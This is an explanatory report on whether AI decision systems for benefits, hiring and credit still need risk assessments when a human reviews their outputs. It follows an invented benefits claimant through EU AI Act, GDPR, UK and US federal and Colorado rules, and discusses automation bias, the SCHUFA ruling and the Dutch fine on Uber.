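# Risk assessment of AI systems that affect rights when a human reviews their outputs

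## What the reviewer does and what a risk assessment covers

Public bodies and companies use AI systems to help decide who receives a benefit, a job interview, a loan or release on bail. Often the system produces a score, a ranking or a recommendation, and a person, the reviewer, makes or confirms the decision. Anyone who buys, runs or regulates such a system needs to know whether it still requires its own risk assessment when a person reviews its outputs. A risk assessment is a documented examination, before and during use, of the harm a system can do, how likely that harm is and what reduces it.

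### One claim, from form to appeal

Maria Lund, an invented applicant, loses her job and asks her city's benefits agency for help with the rent. The agency is the deployer, the body that uses an AI system to make decisions about people. It bought its screening software from the provider, the company that developed the software. Lund is the affected person because the decision changes what she is entitled to.

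The software gathers Lund's application form, her past claims and the earnings her employer reported to the tax office. Her last payment, in April, included pay for six weeks of unused holiday, so the earnings record shows a good income in a month for which she declared none. The payslip she uploaded explains this, but the software does not read payslips. A model trained on the agency's old cases uses the file to estimate the probability that she does not qualify. The estimate is above the agency's threshold, so the software recommends denying the claim. A caseworker opens the file and confirms the recommendation. The next day, the agency informs her by letter that it has refused her claim because of undeclared income and that she has a month to appeal.

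People could have acted on this mistake at several points, and they have very different powers at each.

Before Lund applied, staff at the agency and the provider chose which records to use, which old cases to treat as examples of ineligible claims, and where to draw the line. Their choices affect every applicant, but none of these staff saw Lund's file. For that reason, draft guidance on automated decision-making from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, does not count designing a system or merely typing in its data as human involvement in a decision (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026).

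In this example, only the caseworker can look at Lund's circumstances while the refusal is still a recommendation. Reading the payslip or calling her old employer would settle the matter.

Suppose the agency also has a quality team that samples closed cases each month. The team might notice that holiday pay keeps producing wrong refusals and have the model changed. That would help the next applicant, but it would help Lund only if her case fell into the sample and the agency reopened it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts reviews by whether the reviewer can intervene before the output takes effect. If the agency held back its letters until a Friday check of the whole batch, that check would therefore belong with the caseworker's review despite the delay, not with the monthly sample.

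The last chance for human review is the appeal, where a person looks at Lund's case again with her side of the story, but only if she understands the letter, disputes it in time and can manage without the rent money while she waits. Some systems involve people only at this stage. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), EU rules on online platforms allow software to take down a post by itself, with qualified staff becoming involved afterwards.

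### Human in the loop, and automation bias

The caseworker's position is usually called "human in the loop", but writers use the term in incompatible ways. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) uses it to mean that the AI does the task alone and passes unusual or uncertain cases to a person. Baum and Laux use it in nearly the opposite sense. Their human in the loop is a gate, because the process produces no decision without that person's contribution. Someone who can stop or change a process that would otherwise run to its end is "on the loop" and acts as a switch. The gate is the more useful idea for decisions about people, so here "human in the loop" means an arrangement in which a person must act before an AI output takes effect on someone.

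This definition depends on a person's position in the process, regardless of how well they do the job. Baum and Laux point out that a compulsory sign-off is a gate even if it has become routine. Lund's caseworker was in the loop even if he spent four seconds on her file. Lawyers and regulators therefore add the idea of meaningful human involvement, which requires a reviewer to have the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different decision.

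One reason a reviewer may fall short is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what the system fails to flag, despite evidence against it. The term applies only when the reviewer has that evidence. If the caseworker had Lund's payslip on the screen and confirmed the denial because the software had recommended it, that was automation bias. If the agency never showed him the payslip, he lacked information, and training him to be more sceptical would not have helped Lund. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concludes that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, which some scholars call "quasi-automation".

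### Outputs that decide, recommend or select

Lund's software gave the caseworker a score as a recommendation. Without the caseworker, that score would have been the decision, as in the ICO's example of a social security system that determines by itself whether someone qualifies for a benefit and how much they receive.

A score can also do something less visible, which is to select the people whom a reviewer looks at. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model of this sort. People waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance, and the model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the tool, the employee sees no risk rating and does not know that the model made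 the referral. The department's top official told MPs that staff had rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, as reported in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

A human decides the requests that the model flags, but some other requests are approved without a reviewer, which benefits the people who made them. DWP describes this as a process in which a human always decides, yet its own fairness study, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares payment times for flagged requests with those for requests "approved automatically".

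When a tool flags people for help, those it misses are worse off. DWP also scans about two million messages a month from Universal Credit claimants for signs that someone may come to harm, so that staff can answer those first. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* puts the tool's recall for 2024, the share of urgent messages that it flags, at 79.7 per cent, so about one urgent message in five gets no flag. (Precision, the share of flagged messages that are urgent, was 15.3 per cent, which DWP expects for so rare an event.) Staff still read the unflagged messages in the ordinary course of work, but a missed message waits longer. The true miss rate could be higher. The model was trained on examples from staff who had flagged only messages containing particular key words, so the data may label an urgent message without those words as harmless. If the 2024 figures rest on similar flags, they do not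 count such messages as misses.

In hiring, a low score can mean that nobody reviews the application. Employers told the British regulator, the ICO, that their software only supported decisions, since managers were supposed to go through all the scores. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a case study in which a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice reads the green applications and perhaps some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The employer is using a tool meant for recommending candidates to select them, and applicants for the same job receive different kinds of decision depending on their color rating.

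Cases the system doesn't flag go unreviewed because reviewers work through a list the system produces, and no one is assigned to open the other files. A claimant whose plea for help wasn't flagged gets no letter to appeal against. The agency's statistics are also incomplete, because it learns how a case turned out only if someone reviewed it. An agency can address this by sending reviewers some randomly chosen cases, as DWP does by including a control group in its referrals.

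A rule against automatic rejection can leave the same gap. *AllotNet* (2026), which concerns a model for allocating humanitarian aid, lets the system build a queue for human review but adds that it "may not reject anyone on its own". If the aid runs out halfway down the queue, the people the system placed lower get none, even though no one rejected them.

### What an assessment contains

Risk assessments go by many names, but most have roughly the same parts. The EU's version for high-risk AI is the fundamental rights impact assessment. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes it as a structured process for evaluating, before deployment, how a system may affect human rights. The table shows what the usual parts would mean for Lund's agency, beside what DWP has published about its advances model.

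| Part | For Lund's agency | For the advances model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the score is for, and which uses are off limits | Aiming fraud checks at the riskiest requests |
| Data | Which records feed the model, and which past cases taught it | Claim characteristics and past outcomes; DWP withholds the details |
| Error rates by group | Whether the model errs more often about, say, people with irregular pay | Referral and refusal rates by age, nationality, reported illness and couple status |
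| Consequences | What a wrong refusal does: arrears, perhaps eviction | A median delay of one day for flagged requests that staff approve |
| Safeguards | Review, a letter that gives reasons, appeal | Staff decide without seeing the score; claimants can ask again or appeal |
| Monitoring | Who counts errors after launch, and what triggers a change | Regular fairness analysis; retraining if performance falls or disparities appear |

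The assessor has to split error rates by group, because an average can look acceptable while the errors fall mostly on one kind of applicant. DWP compared two rates for each group: how often the model flagged its requests as high risk, and how often staff then refused the flagged requests. If both rates are high for a group, DWP takes the model to be finding real fraud. If the model flags a group more often but staff do not refuse its flagged requests more often, something may be wrong. DWP found this pattern for people who are not UK nationals. The disparity was greater for some age groups, which were flagged more often and had a lower share of correct flags. DWP judged the concerns minimal, kept the model running and said it would retrain it. DWP could test only age among the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the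 questions about the others.

DWP counts a referral as correct when the employee refuses the request, so it judges the model by the reviewer's decisions. If reviewers and the model share a prejudice or a gap in the evidence, the figures will not show it. Hiding the score from staff helps, since they cannot simply copy it, but it does not remove these shared problems. The one-day delay in the consequences row covers only people whom staff approved, so it leaves out anyone whom staff wrongly refused.

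### What "independent" can mean

An assessment is independent if it was carried out or checked by people who neither built the system nor answer for its use. Lund's caseworker is not an independent assessor, however conscientious he is, because his job is to use the system. DWP's fairness study was not independent either, because the department was examining its own tool.

The most readily available check is another team. For a scanner that reads about 25,000 letters a day and lists claimants who may be vulnerable, DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* mentions internal reviews, the Government Internal Audit Agency and an external assessment, but does not name the assessment's author. How independent such a team is depends on whom it reports to and whether anyone outside reads the result. A Dutch city whose caseworkers use software to help judge welfare claims records a fundamental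 rights assessment in its register of algorithms. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes that instrument as a way to prompt reflection inside the organisation, not a compliance test for outside auditors.

An outside auditor reports to someone else, often a parliament or a council, but chooses its own questions. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) was about money paid out wrongly, and counted one machine learning model in use at DWP and four more in development and testing. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee took up fairness to claimants separately, drawing on evidence from the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The committee found that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and the department promised to publish its analysis of bias.

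A regulator can look at many deployers at once and compare what they claim with what they do. The ICO's inquiry into algorithms in welfare and social care included DWP's systems. Its work on hiring shows why an outside view is useful, since most of the employers thought their managers were making the decisions.

### Three positions on review and assessment

Those who accept that a reviewer will be present still disagree about what follows for assessment.

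Some argue that human review replaces risk assessment. They reason that no output affects anyone until a person accepts it, so that person's judgement is the safeguard and responsibility stays with whoever held it before. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) calls this reasoning "intuitive and politically reassuring" but rejects it.

Others hold that a system needs less assessment if a human reviews its outputs, because the reviewer catches some of the errors, which makes the system less risky than it would be acting alone. DWP's record for its urgent-message tool comes close to this view when it lists, as partial mitigations, that the tool only sets priorities and that staff will answer every message anyway. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) instead bases the strength of the review on the level of risk, so someone has to estimate the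 risk first.

The remaining view is that human review is one more component that must be assessed. A caseworker can fail, as a model or a database can, so the assessment has to cover the whole arrangement. De Troya and colleagues take a similar approach, mapping software, caseworkers, complaints procedures and rules as parts of a single control structure and asking where control could fail. Spatola wants agencies to test whether reviewers can still spot the system's failures after they have grown used to relying on it.

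## European and British rules on human review and the duty to assess

In European and British law, having a human reviewer almost never removes the duty to assess a system. It can, however, stop a different set of rules from applying, those that protect people from decisions a machine makes alone. Deployers can easily confuse the duty with these rules, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains both. Lund's agency could still have to assess its software even if a lawyer correctly said that its refusals are not fully automated.

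### What makes a system high-risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. The provider of such a system must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use, which means identifying and estimating foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and taking measures against them. Whether the Act requires anyone to assess Lund's software therefore depends on whether the software is high-risk.

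Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. The list includes filtering job applications, scoring people for credit and evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits, so it covers Lund's software.

In paragraph 70 of its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission explains that classification depends only on a system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. Software that scores benefit claims has the same purpose whether a caseworker confirms the score or the agency acts on it immediately. The Commission adds that human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems. If a reviewer's presence made a system low-risk, the requirement to have a reviewer would no longer apply.

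The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. It planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. The text was still a draft on 12 November, according to a summary for employers dated that day in Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts, but the Act supports the conclusion about reviewers. Annex III includes systems that assist judges and systems that assist officials who examine asylum applications, even though a person makes the decision in both cases.

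### The four exemptions

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a listed system if the system poses no significant risk of harm, which includes having no material influence on the decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions. The table gives examples of each, based on the Commission's draft.

| Condition | Could be exempt | Not exempt on this ground |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking documents, or labelling some as less useful |
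| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Replacing the person's answer with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending what to do about the claim |

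Under paragraph 71 of the draft, a provider may cite what people do as evidence that the software's own task is narrow or preparatory, or that it only improves work a person has finished. The provider may not exempt a system just by requiring someone to sign off.

Suppose Lund's agency had a second tool that showed the caseworker the rules on holiday pay. He would read the file, apply the rules and reach a view, so the tool could count as preparatory. The screening software gives him a recommendation to refuse. He is just as free to disagree with it, but the Commission considers that a specific recommendation plays a decisive part in the assessment and so cannot be preparatory.

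Only the condition about past decisions mentions human review, and it reverses the usual order: an official decides first, and the software then compares the decision with earlier ones. If a discrepancy leads someone to reopen the case, the Commission expects that person to weigh it alongside the original evidence, and expects the software to explain the discrepancy as well as flag it.

Legal 500 tells employers that the key question is how much the system actually influences the decision. Under the Commission's draft, that question arises only if the system's purpose puts it on the list and the provider claims an exemption.

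The Commission wants the four conditions read narrowly, but a system that meets one of them faces no further test of how much harm it could do. In one of the draft's examples, software finds incomplete forms and starts the process of returning them to applicants, which the Commission thinks could be a narrow procedural task. If the software wrongly returned a complete benefits form, the applicant would wait longer for money, and nobody would have assessed that risk under the AI Act.

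### Profiling and linked systems

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets any of the four conditions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. Merely grouping people by age or height does not necessarily count, because it involves no judgement or prediction.

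Lund's software uses her earnings and past claims to estimate the chance that she does not qualify. This is profiling, so the agency's supplier could not exempt the software even with a good argument that the task was preparatory. The same applies to most software that scores or ranks people for a benefit, a job or a loan. The exemptions mainly help tools that sort documents, search for rules or tidy up text.

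The ban on exempting systems that profile people also protects reviewers. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses AI to find hiring decisions that depart from its policy. The tool cannot be exempt because it profiles the recruiters who conduct the interviews by evaluating their personal characteristics. An employer that uses software to monitor its reviewers may therefore have a second high-risk system.

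A provider cannot gain the exemption by dividing a system into parts that look harmless. If one program copied Lund's earnings into her file, another calculated the score and a third drafted the letter, the Commission would treat the three as a single system under paragraph 75, even though copying figures looks procedural. The reason is that their joint output materially influences the decision. The Commission would do the same with AI agents that pass work to each other. A part can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed or structure the outputs that influence the case.

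### Who checks an exemption

The provider decides whether its own system is exempt. An exemption removes the high-risk duties from the provider and every deployer, so a provider's mistake can lead an agency to skip an assessment it should have made. The provider must document its reasoning before selling the system or putting it into service, and must register the system in a public EU database. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

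*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration of exempt systems, but the European Parliament and the Council kept it and shortened the entry. Providers no longer have to publish a summary of why the system is not high-risk or list the countries where it is available. A lawyer for a rejected applicant can still find out which of the four conditions the provider relies on, but not the reasons. National authorities can request the full assessment.

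The same amendment made it easier to look for bias in exempt systems. Providers and deployers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could harm people's rights. Previously, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. The new rule does not require anyone to look for bias.

### Oversight as a legal duty

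The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and divides the work between provider and deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its outputs, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. The article explicitly names automation bias and requires providers to enable reviewers to remain aware of it.

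Article 26 requires the deployer to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. Lund's agency would breach this duty if it assigned reviews to a caseworker who was not allowed to depart from the recommendation.

According to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, human oversight should prevent or reduce risks, in particular those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider cannot know which risks persist until it has assessed them, so it cannot use human review as a reason to skip the assessment.

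The Act sets the number of reviewers for one kind of system, software that identifies people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this rule for police and border authorities. The Act still classifies these systems as high-risk when both reviewers are in place.

The Act does not specify how many wrong outputs a reviewer must catch or how long a review should take. Technical standards could make the duty more precise, but they are late. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one standard for the high-risk rules, on quality management, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

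The legislators also relaxed a training rule that covers all AI systems, including exempt ones. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026, they have had to support the development of that knowledge but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. For high-risk systems, Article 26 still requires competent reviewers.

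### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The provider's risk management covers the product in general. Article 27 adds an assessment by the deployer, which knows who its applicants are and how its staff work. Three groups of deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply, are exempt.

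Lund's agency must carry out an assessment because it is a public body. It has to describe the process in which it will use the software, how long and how often it will do so, who is likely to be affected, the specific harms they face, and what it will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. It must also describe how it will carry out human oversight, including what its caseworkers do, so it could not cite them as a reason to skip the assessment. The agency must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the assessment when the facts change.

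Article 27 does not cover an ordinary private employer, even if its hiring software is high-risk, so the Act does not require the employer to assess in advance how its use of the software could affect applicants' rights. Applicants depend on data protection law for that assessment. Under the Act, the software's provider must still manage the risks, and the employer must assign competent reviewers and monitor the system.

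Some deployers must carry out assessments under both laws. The 2026 amendment lets them reuse or refer to relevant parts of a data protection assessment. The AI Office, part of the Commission, must produce a questionnaire to simplify the work.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

Most of these duties are not yet in force. EU legislators moved the start date for systems listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies hoping for another delay that the new date does not depend on the standards being ready.

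A system already on the market before the start date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, so some older systems may never have to comply. The test applies to the type and model, not to each copy, so a company that lawfully sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could sell the same tool to new employers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

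If Lund's agency already uses its software, it could therefore lawfully wait until 2030 to produce a fundamental rights impact assessment, and a private lender with an unchanged model might never have to produce one. This is true whether or not a human reviews the outputs.

### What "solely" means in data protection law

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and already requires many of these deployers to assess their systems. Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the similar wording in Article 35(3)(a), which sets out when an assessment is required, omits "solely".

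Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person is entitled at least to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

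Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. Under Article 35(3)(a), for example, an organisation must carry out an assessment if it makes decisions with legal or similarly significant effects based on a systematic and extensive evaluation of people. The evaluation must be "based on automated processing", but not necessarily solely on it.

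In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities concluded from this difference that Article 35 also covers decisions that are not wholly automated. In their guidelines, they also said that the organisation should record in the assessment how far people are involved in the decision and at what stage. Lund's agency scores all its applicants and refuses benefits partly because of those scores, so it must carry out an assessment no matter how carefully its caseworkers review them.

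Outside that example, such as when an organisation evaluates only a few people or uses the results for something minor, it has to decide whether a high risk is likely. A good reviewer might be relevant to that decision, which would fit the view that review justifies less assessment. An agency that scores every applicant for a benefit could not rely on this argument, because the GDPR expressly requires an assessment in its case.

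Under Article 22, the quality of the review does matter. According to the 2018 guidelines, organisations cannot avoid the article by inventing human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If Lund's caseworker spent four seconds on her file and never saw her payslip, the agency would struggle to show that the refusal was not fully automated. Lund could then invoke Article 22. The agency would owe the impact assessment whether or not the review was adequate.

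These rules may change. The Commission's original proposal to simplify data protection law, from November 2025, would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has since agreed its position on the proposal, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported in December.

### When the score is the decision

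In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU decided a case in which one company produced a score and another acted on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score for her. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

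The Court held (C-634/21) that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also worried that if Article 22 applied only to the bank's final step, the applicant might be unable to demand an explanation from anyone. The bank could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which knew how it worked, claimed not to decide anything.

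A score can therefore still fall under Article 22 when a bank employee reviews it before the bank refuses a loan. This depends on how much weight the score carries in practice, and the Court did not say how much is enough. If a bank lends to a third of low scorers after reading their accounts, Article 22 might or might not apply.

The judgment applies less directly to Lund's agency, which both runs the software and makes the decision, so there is no gap between two organisations to close. The dispute would be about whether the caseworker's involvement was real. The judgment also does not change the duty to carry out an impact assessment, which never depended on the decision being solely automated.

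### The Dutch fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

The case began in France, where a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of 171 drivers. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority investigated. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had blocked drivers' accounts, which stopped them from earning money through Uber. The blocks were temporary for suspected fraud, and temporary or permanent for poor customer ratings.

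The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case with the Dutch authority. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes the finding as a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice of 8 October from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection regulators.

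The size of the fine shows how costly it can be to have no reviewer, but the authority did not have to decide how much review is enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had faced that question in April 2023, in a case other drivers brought against Uber. Uber argued that its staff had taken part in decisions to deactivate drivers for suspected fraud. The court held that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated.

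If people had genuinely reviewed Uber's decisions, Article 22 might not have applied. Uber would still have had to carry out an impact assessment, because it was using software to evaluate thousands of drivers and cutting off people's income based on the results.

### Britain after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that have been in force since February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone in most circumstances, as long as they inform the people affected and let them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

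The new law also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so the quality of the review matters. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

In its draft guidance, the ICO applies this test to each decision, not to the whole process. In its red, amber and green hiring example, a candidate whom the manager rejects after a glance may therefore have received an automated decision, in which case the employer owes that person the safeguards. An employer that assumes every decision is made by a human will probably not have set them up.

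The 2025 Act did not extend the test of meaningful involvement to the duty to assess, and Britain's version of Article 35 still does not contain the word "solely". The ICO's list of processing that requires an impact assessment includes decisions about access to a service, opportunity or benefit that are based "to any extent" on automated decision-making, so an employer or agency must assess such processing however good its human reviewers are.

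Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act's high-risk class, but the Equality Act 2010 requires its public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, even when a person reviews a system's outputs. In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied this duty to South Wales Police, which had used live facial recognition to search crowds in Cardiff for people on a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a resident, argued that the force had never properly examined whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities.

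As a safeguard, the force had officers check every match before anyone acted on it. A lower court had given weight to this, but the Court of Appeal held that it did not satisfy the equality duty. The judges explained that the duty concerns the process a public body follows before and while it uses a system, and that people also make mistakes when they identify faces. The police broke the law by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, even though Bridges had not proved that it was.

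## United States rules on human review and the duty to assess

No general American law requires an organisation to assess an AI system before using it to make decisions about people. The duties depend on whether the organisation is a federal agency and, if it is not, on the state or city where it operates. Four sets of rules show how much the duties vary: White House instructions to federal agencies, a Colorado law on automated decisions, California's privacy regulations and a New York City law on hiring tools.

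European law mostly ties the duty to assess to a system's purpose, which a reviewer cannot change. Under the American rules, the duties depend on how much the system's output counts in the decision. A reviewer who signs off after barely looking at the file does not change any of these duties. But an organisation whose staff weigh plenty of other evidence can argue that the output counted for little. If it is right, most or all of the duties no longer apply, including any duty to assess.

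### Federal agencies and the "principal basis" test

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, has issued two memoranda on the agencies' own use of AI. The Biden administration's M-24-10, from March 2024, set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, which calls such uses "high-impact".

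Both memoranda apply the practices when an AI output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with legal, material, binding or similarly significant effects, for example on someone's civil rights or access to government services. Neither memorandum defines "principal basis". The word "a" suggests that a decision can have several principal bases, so an agency could not avoid the practices just by pointing to a second important factor. The practices do not apply when the output is a minor factor among many.

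A reviewed output can therefore fall outside the test only if it carries little weight. Human review alone does not exempt it, since both memoranda require agencies to have human oversight of systems that meet the test. The EU's AI Act has the same structure.

Suppose Lund had applied to a federal housing programme that used the same software. The score would plainly be a principal basis for the refusal if the caseworker confirmed the recommendation after four seconds, but the agency could argue otherwise if he read her payslip, called her old employer and reached his own view. The agency makes this judgement itself. Both memoranda presume that certain listed uses are covered, including decisions about eligibility for benefits, but an agency can conclude in writing that a listed use does not meet the definition.

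An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, under conditions like those in which staff will use it. The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data and the harm it might do. Someone who was not directly involved in developing the system must review the work, but that person can work for the same agency. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and offer an appeal to the people it affects.

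M-24-10 also required agencies to check for unlawful discrimination and to notify people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. M-25-21 has no separate requirement for either, although its impact assessment still covers civil rights.

In the December 2024 government-wide inventory, 37 agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI and classed 227 of them, about one in eight, as affecting rights or safety. The agencies classified their own systems, so the count alone does not show how many of the other uses were harmless and how many were consequential but had outputs that the agency did not consider a principal basis for a decision.

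M-25-21 required agencies to document by April 2026 that their high-impact systems followed the practices, and to stop using any system that did not. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice, for instance if following it would seriously impede critical operations, and limited pilot projects are exempt.

### Colorado's 2024 act and its repeal

Colorado came closer than the others to a European-style duty to assess. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision about someone, such as whether to hire them or lend to them. An output was a substantial factor if it helped make the decision and could change the result. Most scores that a manager reads before deciding would meet that definition, even if the manager reviews them carefully.

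The 2024 act would have required most deployers to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. Each assessment had to analyse the risk of discrimination and describe the steps taken against it. No deployer had to do this, because legislators postponed the act and then replaced it.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). The law firm Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) describes the new law as "something of a reset". It requires companies to keep records, tell people about automated tools, explain refusals, let people correct their data, and offer human review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not require an impact assessment.

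The closest it comes is requiring developers, the companies that supply the tools, to tell deployers about known risks and limitations. A developer that has never tested whether its software scores older applicants too low may have no known limitation to report. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked the public whether developers should have to disclose the tests they had run, or admit that they had run none.

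The risk of a lawsuit still gives companies a reason to test their tools. The new law leaves Colorado's discrimination laws in place, lets courts divide the blame between developer and deployer, and provides that using an automated tool is no defence.

The law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services and public benefits. Mondaq (2026) reported that in October the Department of Law said the law does not apply to state and local governments, and only encouraged them to comply voluntarily when they provide essential services. A Colorado city that used Lund's software would therefore probably not owe her an assessment or an explanation under this law.

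### What it takes to "materially influence" a decision

The new Colorado law applies only if an output "materially influences" a consequential decision. This means the output must be more than a de minimis (negligible) factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Clerical and trivial uses do not count.

Much then depends on what counts as de minimis. In August 2026 the Department of Law proposed two definitions and asked for comments. Under the first, an output would be de minimis only if its effect was trifling, and it would not be enough that other factors mattered more. Under the second, an output could be de minimis if other, independent information played a significantly larger role.

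A manager might read a candidate's work samples, interview her for an hour and also see that the software gave her 82 out of 100. If the score influenced the manager slightly, it would probably count under the first standard but might not under the second. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog, judged that the second standard would make it easier for companies to claim that a tool fell outside the law. The department chose the second standard. Mondaq's *Revised Draft Rules For The Colorado ADMT Act And Conversational AI Act* (2026) noted that this choice brought Colorado closer to California, but that Colorado differed in an important way by adding a presumption that companies have to rebut.

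The Department of Law adopted its rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026) quotes the central provision in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. If a tool produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person, and the deployer reviews that output before or during the decision, the state presumes that the output materially influenced the decision.

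Earlier drafts had a further condition, that the decision be consistent with the output. Staney and Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) both describe the adopted trigger without it. If the condition was dropped, an employer that hires someone the software ranked last also starts out under the presumption, though the employer could easily rebut it.

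### How an employer can rebut the presumption

The employer has to produce evidence about the person who made the decision. According to Staney, the adopted rules accept evidence that:

- the person independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output;
- they had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- they had the authority to conduct their own review;
- they had the expertise to do it;
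- the employer made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

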